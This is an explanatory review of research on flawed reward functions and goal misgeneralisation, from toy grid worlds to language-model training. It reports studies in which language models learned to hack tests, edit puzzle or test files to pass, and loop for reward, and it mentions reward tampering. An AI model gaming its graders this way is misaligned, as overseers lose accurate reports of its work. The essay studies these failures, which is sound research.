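For example, a company might train a help-desk model that can give a long answer, a short answer or no answer. The grader gives these 3, 2 and 0 points. The company actually prefers short answers, and would have given 2, 3 and 0. If the model starts by choosing each option a third of the time, and training always changes these proportions in the direction that raises the score fastest, it goes through these stages:

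| Stage | Long | Short | None | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| No unanswered questions left | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3 | 2 |

At first, training mainly reduces the number of unanswered questions, which raises both the grader's score and the true reward, which reflects what the company wants. Once every question gets an answer, the only way to raise the score is to replace short answers with long ones, and this lowers the true reward.

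In the general version, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. Frequencies can't be negative, so the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid, and training moves the policy roughly in the proxy's direction. As long as the angle between that direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90°, the true reward rises too. When the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face instead, which may lower the true reward. In the help-desk example, the point reaches a face when no unanswered questions are left.

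Karwowski and colleagues use this picture to work out when to stop training. Their rule is to stop when the score's rise per unit of distance travelled falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the largest angle the designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. In the help-desk example, the angle is about 38°. A designer who knew this would stop at the second stage, with a true reward of 2.4. A designer who thought the angle was at most 15° would continue to the end and get a true reward of 2.

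A designer can't calculate the angle from the proxy alone and has to estimate it, for instance by asking experts to judge some of the results. Caution can also lead to a worse result. If the company did prefer long answers, as the grader's scores imply, a designer who allowed for 38° would still stop at the second stage and get 2.6 instead of 3.

Karwowski and colleagues tested thousands of combinations of small simulated environments and reward functions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. Their rule for stopping training early prevented every fall, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The 19.3% figure doesn't estimate how often a human designer's mistake causes such a fall, because they made the flawed rewards by blending randomly generated functions. Still, it shows that an agent can finish training on a flawed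 reward function without getting worse by the designer's standard.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

One kind of flaw that is easier to analyse can arise when designers add rewards for progress to guide learning. An agent may then earn more reward by repeating the same progress than by finishing the task.

Suppose a racing agent gets 1 point for each visit to a checkpoint and 10 points for finishing, which ends the race. From the checkpoint, it takes five steps either to loop back to the checkpoint or to reach the finish. If we count from the moment of the first visit, the two returns are:

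Looping for ever: 1 + γ⁵ + γ¹⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ⁵)

Finishing: 1 + 10γ⁵

With a discount factor of 0.99, looping is worth about 20.4 and finishing about 10.5, so the best policy never finishes. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 reduces these values to about 2.4 and 6.9, so the best policy goes straight to the finish. The best policy switches at a discount factor of about 0.98, even though the rewards stay the same.

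However, lowering the discount factor does not reliably fix the problem, because looping would be better even at 0.9 if the finish were 19 or more steps from the checkpoint. Potential-based shaping is safer. It in effect subtracts the checkpoint's point when the agent leaves, so looping gains nothing.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use a three-state example to show how small such a mistake can be. In the common state, the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave has a small probability of success. A successful attempt takes the agent to the means state, where the reward is −1 per step. The agent can stay there or move to the end state, which gives a large reward and returns it to the common state.

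Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the end earns 100. An agent that always moves on from the means needs 102 steps per cycle on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the proxy gives the means +1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, the full cycle scores about 0.99 per step, but staying at the means scores 1. A reward for the means only a hundredth as large as the reward for the end is therefore enough to make the best policy under the proxy stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible.

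Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and a promising but unrewarding state is easy to revisit, but they have proved it only for their three-state example. They compare policies by average reward per step, which does not discount the future, so their example is more like the race with a discount factor of 0.99 than the one with 0.9.

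Training a reward model on human choices can introduce the same mistake. People tend to prefer situations that lead to good outcomes, but a standard training method assumes that they are judging only what has happened so far. Marklund and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent learned the game Montezuma's Revenge from a reward model trained this way. The agent had to use a ladder to get to a key, but the model rewarded it for reaching the top of the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

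We can correctly predict that an agent will fall short of the best policy and still not know whether it will do harm. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that theories of misspecification usually measure the distance from the best possible result. They propose comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. By that standard, the agent stuck at the means does harm if the world would otherwise have stayed in the common state. The help-desk model is still useful after its true reward falls from 2.4 to 2.

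### Why a loophole can go unused

Calculations like these identify the best policy under a flawed reward, but an agent may never find that policy. Krakovna and colleagues note that a strong algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so a reward function that has worked well for years can fail when someone improves the algorithm.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for language models. In its task, a model must use arithmetic to combine a set of numbers into a target. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can change both. It earns the reward for correctness if the test passes, whether it solved the puzzle or tampered with the files. The researchers could also check answers against the original puzzle, so they knew exactly when a model had cheated.

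Eight models were trained on this reward by reinforcement learning. Only two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at solving the puzzles. Anyone who had found the loophole and predicted cheating would have been wrong about three-quarters of the models.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not cheated, a common preparatory step before reinforcement learning. They used about 15,600 worked solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only solutions that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, several of the fine-tuned models began to cheat within 100 training steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its attempts. Llama3.1-8B still almost never cheated.

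In another test on three small models, the researchers raised the proportion of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% while keeping the total number of examples fixed, and cheating took hold earlier. When they removed every cheating example before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it hardly cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. The loophole was present throughout, so knowing the reward function would not have let an observer predict which of these results to expect or how a model would cheat. Of two models the researchers examined closely, one tampered with the test and the other changed the puzzle.

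Models can also discover a loophole while they work, without any further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games that contained a deliberate loophole. They often needed several games to find it, and two of the five models never used it in these trials. A model that had used it once almost always used it again. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites research suggesting that whether a model chooses an exploit over the honest solution depends on how complicated the exploit is by comparison and how well the model can search for alternatives.

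### When the reward does not distinguish the exploit

In some cases the intended behaviour and the exploit earn the same score. Boat Race, a simple version of the Coast Runners problem, comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments. The agent should go round a track clockwise. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) describes the track as eight squares, four of them with arrows. Entering an arrow square in the right direction adds 3 to the score, and every step subtracts 1.

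A lap takes eight steps and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. An agent can also step off an arrow square and back on again, which takes two steps and earns 3 − 2 = 1. Doing this four times earns the same reward as a lap in the same number of steps. Someone who worked out the best policy from the reward function would find a tie between racing and stepping back and forth.

In practice, the agents tend to fail at the intended task. The two algorithms in the 2017 study earned high rewards but did badly on a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports that an agent trained only on the visible reward finds the exploit by itself.

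Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the environments to text and gave them to language models. Without training on the task, GPT-5-mini fell into the two-square loop, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. The researchers then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and all four learned the loop. The two largest earned about 22 of a possible 25 in visible reward. Their hidden score was near 0, while completing laps would have given them about 50.

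Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. The models are competent enough to find a nearby source of reward at once, and then never try anything else. The researchers tried more detailed feedback on individual steps, prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory and extra randomness, but none of these fixed the problems in the environments where they were tested. But poor exploration can't fully explain the result in Boat Race. Laps earn no more than the loop, so a model that had tried both would still have had no reason to prefer laps.

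Their explanation works better for an environment called Island Navigation, where the reward function matches what the designers want. The agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, and it loses 1 point for each step. Entering the water ends the episode, so a model that walks straight into it loses fewer points than one that wanders without finding the goal. Most of the models learned to head for the water, although reaching the goal would have earned far more. In one training run, the largest model did learn to reach the goal. Since a sound reward function can produce a flawed agent, a flaw in an agent is not good evidence of a flaw in its reward.

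### Reward functions tuned to one algorithm

Designers usually revise a reward function by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 experts, and 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. A designer who works this way keeps whichever reward function trains a good agent with the algorithm at hand, and that function may not work with another algorithm.

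The researchers tested this with a simulated animal on a small grid. Its task is to avoid hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the animal can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the task. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. For 107 functions written by experts, most correlations between the rankings from different algorithms were also close to 0. With one of these functions, one algorithm trained a good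 agent and another trained an agent that barely ate.

The researchers also asked 30 experts to design a reward function for the task. The intended behaviour was the best policy under 25 of the 30 final functions when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but under only 14 when food and water were in opposite corners. One expert gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, explaining that being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The best policy under that function is to stay by the water and drink for ever, because the expert had rewarded a means to the goal as if it were the goal. Most of the experts judged each state separately, without considering how the points would add up.

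A reward function with the right best policy could still be overfitted to the algorithm its designer used. Of 22 experts who had tried several functions and chosen one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that with at least one standard algorithm their final choice did much worse than a function they had discarded. Knowing which algorithm the designer used, and whether the new agent will use the same one, therefore helps predict what the agent will learn.

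### Predicting when hacking will take over

If the reward function alone is not enough, an observer can add information about the rest of the training. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) tried this in *SimHack* with language models that were learning to write programs and could exploit known loopholes in the grading. They recorded 325 training runs and noted when hacking first appeared in at least half of a model's attempts.

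A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. With the same starting model, the timing changed with the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each one and the learning rate. Results also differed between runs with identical set-ups.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probability that the model will solve it, hack it or do something else. After each simulated batch of attempts, the simulator adjusts these probabilities in a way learned from real training runs. Using ten runs of a small model, it predicted when hacking would take over in eight new set-ups with a larger model. Its median predictions were off by about 11%, compared with about 24% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. The researchers then used the simulator to reorder the same problems, which nearly doubled the length of training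 before hacking took over.

These predictions required a reliable detector for the hack and earlier runs on the same set of problems. The method can therefore estimate when models will start to exploit a known loophole, but not whether they will find one that nobody has noticed.

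## Whether a correct reward can teach the wrong goal

A reward function can reward exactly what its designer wants and still teach the wrong goal, because another goal may earn the same reward in every training situation. If the agent competently pursues that other goal once the two conflict, the failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The term doesn't cover an agent that stops acting competently in a new situation.

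### How two goals can fit the same training

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a small example that involves no neural network. An assistant learns to book flights for a user, Alice, by looking for a scoring rule that reproduces her past choices. The rule gives a weight to the price, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night, then adds up the results. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three and dislikes stops most. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 would describe someone who likes expensive night flights. On one of the trips in the training data, both sets of weights give the highest score to the flight Alice took:

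| Flight | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop, night, price 7 (Alice's choice) | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, price 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, price 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights also fit the only other trip in the training data. Suppose Alice then has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight priced at 3 and a night flight priced at 9. Under her weights the flights score −3 and −12, but under the other weights they score 3 and 11, so an assistant that learned the other weights would book the night flight, which she likes less. The training data contained no mistakes, but on both trips the only non-stop flight happened to leave at night, and Alice dislikes stops enough to have taken it.

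Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. They prove that if a training method might produce any agent that performs perfectly in such an environment, and the two goals require very different behaviour in some situation outside training, then the method might produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal there.

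Their result shows what is possible but not how likely it is. Real training methods are more likely to produce some perfectly performing agents than others, because networks and algorithms have inductive biases, meaning that they learn some solutions more readily.

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. An engineer labels training examples that are simple enough to label without error. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would think. Both fit these labels, and they differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer makes mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, only the second fits, so every fully capable agent predicts the engineer's opinion. The learned goal can therefore be easier to predict when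 the grader makes mistakes than when the grader makes none.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment on this problem uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

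The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in new levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained this way earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it probably collected coins only when it bumped into them.

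"Run to the end" is still a loose description of the goal. PPO trains a critic, which estimates future reward, alongside the policy. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. Langosco and colleagues then changed the game so that the agent could pass through the wall. If the policy had been aiming for the states the critic rated highest, the agent would have stopped at the wall, but it kept going right in all 114 trials. The same rewards had taught the critic and the policy different substitutes for the coin: reaching the wall for the critic, and moving right for the policy.

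Small changes to the training levels largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the levels, the agents went for it far more often in the tests. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The reward function was the same in all these runs, so someone who knew it but not where the coins were during training could not have predicted which agents would go for them.

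Other games in the same study show that an agent can learn a wrong goal even when that goal doesn't fit the training perfectly. In one maze, the researchers placed cheese at random within a region in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though reaching the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese. In another game, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only the chests earned reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. Unlike the agents in the previous section, which got stuck on a means because a designer had rewarded it, this agent treated keys as worth collecting for themselves even though no one had rewarded them.

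### Why correct feedback is not enough

Shah and colleagues distinguish incorrect feedback from correct feedback that doesn't establish which goal the designer wants. They found an example of the latter in an agent built by other researchers. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order sometimes went first, and the agent learned to follow it. When Shah and colleagues substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it too, repeatedly losing reward.

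This agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. Getting reward was one of the goals that fit its training, but the agent had evidently not learned that goal. Because other agents could learn it, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation.

The length of training episodes can change which goal an agent learns. In a grid game, agents earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught them. Shields earned no reward, but they destroyed any monster that ran into the agent. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around, so they learned to collect shields. In a test of 200 steps, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced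 the game without monsters, and they switched to apples.

In principle, running the reward function on the bad behaviour can distinguish this problem from reward hacking. The behaviour scores well if the agent is hacking the reward and badly if the agent has a misgeneralised goal. The check is harder to apply when the reward comes from people's judgements. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting when asked. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had trained mostly on harmless questions and had learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the model was doing what its reward favoured.

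Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, and they say these examples are weak evidence of how common it is. They recommend more varied training but acknowledge that designers cannot anticipate every feature that might change later. For instance, someone training an assistant before COVID-19 to arrange dinners with friends would have had no obvious reason to include a pandemic in the training.

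### When the random seed decides

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

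In one experiment, researchers trained 100 agents to find a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines each agent's initial weights and training levels. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most agents chose the gem, as before. When the line was green instead, many chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

This seems to result from how computers store colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. The agent comes to rely on one of them arbitrarily, and training never penalises the choice. In a version with a plain black background, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for about 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

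In a larger batch of 512 agents trained to find a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. An observer could predict how often each preference will appear by studying many such agents. But the reward function and a full description of the training procedure may not be enough to predict what a single agent will prefer.

### Goals left over from earlier training

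Most of these experiments trained an agent on a single task. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines what happens when an agent learns one goal and then another, as language models do when developers train them in stages.

Their agents moved through small mazes, looking for an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and all other steps gave −0.1. The researchers trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which could be any of the red or black objects. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108 training sequences. Another 190 sequences included a second object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

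Each agent then faced all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. The objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. The training rewards did not determine which object to choose in most pairs, so the agents might have wandered at random or chosen inconsistently.

The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as chess federations rate players, so that a larger gap between two scores meant a more reliable preference. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. A short list of numbers can therefore summarise much of what an agent will do in mazes it has never seen, although this does not show that the network stores a score for each object.

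The scores also revealed some patterns:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses had the strongest effect of all. The weakest feature was black, which was also the colour of the walls. There were exceptions, though. An agent trained on a red diamond cared more about red than about diamonds.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although its second goal was neither.
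- A feature that both goals shared gained strength and held back the new one. After training on a red diamond, an agent trained on a red cross became more attached to red. It cared much less about crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.
- Order mattered when the two goals shared a feature. When they had nothing in common, reversing the order made little difference.

Shape dominated here, whereas colour seemed to matter more in the earlier maze with the yellow gem. Brown and Young attribute their result to the type of image-processing network they used, which other researchers have found to favour shape.

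### Predicting the goal from the training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the sequence of goals alone, with a method they call latent policy gradients. Instead of training a network with 4.8 million parameters, it simulates training on a few numbers that represent how much the agent values each colour and shape. In outline, it works like this:

1. The value of an object, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
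2. The simulated agent reaches the object with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v), and otherwise reaches nothing.
3. In each stage of training, the method adjusts the values step by step to increase p + τh(p). The term h(p) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when p is 50%, so it stops the values from growing for ever. The adjustment settles when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
4. The next stage starts from the values that the previous one left.
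5. To predict a choice between two objects, the method gives each object a weight of e^v and gives reaching neither a weight of 1. The probability of each outcome is its share of the total.

In a simple version, every feature starts at 0 and learns at the same speed, and τ is 0.5, so training continues until the goal is worth 2. Training on a red diamond then raises red and diamond to 1 each. If the next goal is a red cross, the agent already values it at 1 because it is red. Only 1 more is needed, and red and cross share it equally:

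| Training | Value of red | Value of diamond | Value of cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent in the second row was trained last on a cross but values diamonds more. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would choose the diamond about 51% of the time and the cross about 31%. The agent in the third row would do the reverse. If the goals were a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 1 whichever goal came first. This simple arithmetic therefore reproduces the persistence of early goals, the strengthening of shared features and the effect of order.

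The full method also lets features learn at different speeds and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses 57 numbers, which Brown and Young fitted to the agents' observed choices and used for all 298 agents. If we ignore the small starting values, the fitted numbers imply that training on a red cross puts about two-thirds of the value on the shape, and that training on a red diamond puts slightly more than half on the colour.

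Using the whole training sequence, the method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer 87.7% of the time, again leaving out near-ties. It was right 77.3% of the time when it used only the last stage. The last reward function alone therefore predicted preferences better than chance, but with nearly twice as many errors as the whole sequence. The difference is probably larger for agents with two goals, because the 298 agents include some that trained in a single stage, for which the last stage is the whole history.

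Including the order of the goals improved accuracy little overall. A version given both goals but not their order was right 87.1% of the time. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered the three figures to 79.0% for the full sequence, 78.6% without the order and 71.7% for the last stage alone.

Even when Brown and Young fitted the numbers only to agents with one stage of training, the method predicted the behavior of agents with two stages much better than the version that used only the last stage. This is encouraging for predicting an agent's goals before training it. But the training history was useful only together with the 57 numbers, which came from watching similar agents make choices. Someone who knew every reward function in the sequence but had no such agents to study would not know that crosses count for more than diamonds.

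Brown and Young used one type of network, one algorithm and at most two training stages. They trained each agent with only one seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that some of the preferences Brown and Young recorded would change with a different seed. They also knew in advance which features mattered, because they had built every object from a colour and a shape. Nobody has a comparable list of features for a language model, whose dispositions before reinforcement learning come from a far larger first stage of training.

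### Choosing the training levels to expose a wrong goal

If the reward function is correct and the problem is the training situations, a designer could keep the reward and change how training selects those situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Suppose a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 999 levels out of 1,000. Ignoring discounting, a mouse that always runs to that corner gets at least 99.9% of the available reward. Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels, but never does so perfectly, so it may well stop with a mouse whose goal is to reach the corner rather than the cheese. Researchers have proved that this can happen whenever the proportion of levels that distinguish the two goals is smaller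 than the shortfall in average reward allowed in training.

Their alternative, minimax regret, is based on regret, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the agent learns to make it small there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret in 999 of the levels, so the adversary keeps giving it the remaining level until it learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent comes within a small margin of the ideal result of this training, it also comes within that margin of the best possible reward on any mix of levels the adversary could choose. The designer does not need to know in advance what the wrong goal might be.

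They compared ordinary training with two practical versions of the regret-based method in three grid games. In two of the games, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated it from the right one. In the third, about 1% was enough. In the cheese game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower rates. The strongest version, which could edit levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible reward exactly, worked well in every game even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals. So the rule for choosing levels changed the goal that the agents learned, even though the reward function stayed the same.

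Exact regret is rarely available outside a small game, so the practical estimate compares the agent's current reward in a level with the highest it has ever earned there. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by chance in the levels that mattered, so the estimate understated how much better they could have done. Because it relied on these estimates, the strongest method did worse than ordinary training.

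The adversary also has to find the revealing levels. The simpler method can only replay levels that have already appeared in training, so it fails when revealing levels are too rare. If there are none, the method that edits levels can still succeed, but only if its edits can create them.

The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct in those rare levels, which a designer is least likely to have checked. If the reward is wrong there, the adversary may keep selecting those levels and train the agent on the mistake.

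## How much depends on the starting model and the prompts

With the same reward function and training tasks, a designer can still get a different agent by starting from a different model or wording the prompts differently. For language models, a short formula describes part of this effect.

### How reward combines with the starting model

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, include in their training objective the penalty, weighted by β, that the first section described for leaving the starting model. Leaving aside the details of their algorithm, training maximises the average, over the model's replies, of

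reward − β × log(new probability / old probability)

The old probability is the starting model's chance of giving a particular reply, and the new probability is the trained model's. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise the average, so this expression must have the same value for every reply. Rearranging it gives

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

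The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". After multiplying, we rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model hacks its tests in 0.1% of attempts and works honestly in the rest, and that a hack earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0. With β = 0.1, the hack's probability is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. That gives 22, against 0.999 for honest work, so the best policy hacks about 96% of the time. With β = 0.5 the multiplier is only about 7.4, and the best policy hacks less than 1% of the time. A rarer hack needs a weaker penalty before it takes over:

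| β | Hacking if it starts at 0.1% | Hacking if it starts at 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The reward function is the same in every cell of this table. Mallen and Shlegeris compared training to Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence, and the formula has the same form. Each probability also depends on the prompt, so an instruction that makes hacking more likely before training has much the same effect as a different starting model.

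Without a penalty, the length of training has a similar effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) models a single update as multiplying each old probability by e^(ηA), where η is the step size and A is how much better than average the choice scored. If a hack keeps an advantage of 1 over honest work and η is 0.1, a hundred updates multiply its odds by e¹⁰, the same factor that a penalty of β = 0.1 would allow.

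Both calculations assume that the model samples the hack often enough for training to reinforce it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes arithmetic experiments in which the grader wrongly rewarded any reply with a certain feature. The damage depended on the extra reward for the feature multiplied by how often the model produced it at the start. When the grader rewarded the word "python", the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. Accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the rewarded feature was a reply that opened with "Certainly".

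### Improving on random rewards

Random errors in the reward usually do less harm than errors a model can exploit. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned the reward. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Across all questions, a right answer still earned a reward 60% of the time and a wrong one 40%, which left a difference of 0.2 to learn from. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, although that leaves a larger difference of 0.4.

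Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. We would expect a model to learn nothing useful from random rewards, because right and wrong answers earn the same reward on average. The same random rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

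Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm, GRPO. Clipping limits how far a word's probability can move in one round, typically to a fifth of its previous value, to keep training stable. A word with a probability of 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while a word at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. In their account, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, even when the rewards are random.

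Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons through a problem by writing code, without running it. During training on uninformative rewards, the share of its answers that used code rose from 65% to over 90%. Since the model tends to do better when it reasons in code, strengthening this habit raises its score. A model without a similarly useful habit has less to gain from such training.

Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by switching clipping off. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved, and sometimes it got worse with clipping on. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of the words in their runs, and they calculated that it contributed less than a seventeenth as much to the updates as everything else did. The model's replies became less varied with clipping and more varied without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. Clipping therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of the gain, though Shao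 and colleagues may still be right that training strengthened an existing habit.

### Memorised answers and poor baselines

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training data had included the MATH-500 test. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On problems published after Qwen's release, Qwen completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

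Wu and colleagues generated random arithmetic expressions to test the models on problems they could not have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly made it worse.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall inside the network. As they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with incorrect rewards, it became more confident of the right answers to MATH-500 problems but worse at predicting the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo became worse on both measures. They traced the recall of memorised answers to a few layers in the middle of the Qwen network, and could raise or lower the model's performance on the contaminated problems by strengthening or weakening particular units in those layers. This is good evidence that random or incorrect rewards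 can bring out memorised answers, at least in the Qwen models.

Part of the gain may also be an artefact of how researchers measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse when questions came in the official chat format, which the models had not been trained on. Much of the apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the score it could already reach without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticised several papers, including one by Shao and colleagues, for comparing trained models with baselines that were too low.

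*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by some of the researchers behind the random-reward result, reported that changing the prompt could have nearly as large an effect as random rewards. Without any training, a prompt the paper calls spurious raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% compared with the default prompt. If a prompt alone can do this, a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards is weaker evidence that the model learned any mathematics.

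### Gains that memorisation does not explain

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more likely to benefit from random rewards. Suppose a model gives 16 answers to a question and n are right. They calculate that correct rewards would give the right answers a combined advantage of n(16 − n)/16, which is 4 if half the answers are right and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards lose all of this advantage on average, so a model that usually answers correctly loses less and its training is steadier.

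This can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but not why those models improve. The average advantage of a right answer is zero once we subtract the loss, however strong the model is. The calculation also gives 1.75 when only two of the 16 answers are right, although Chen and colleagues add that a stronger model loses less through rewards for wrong answers.

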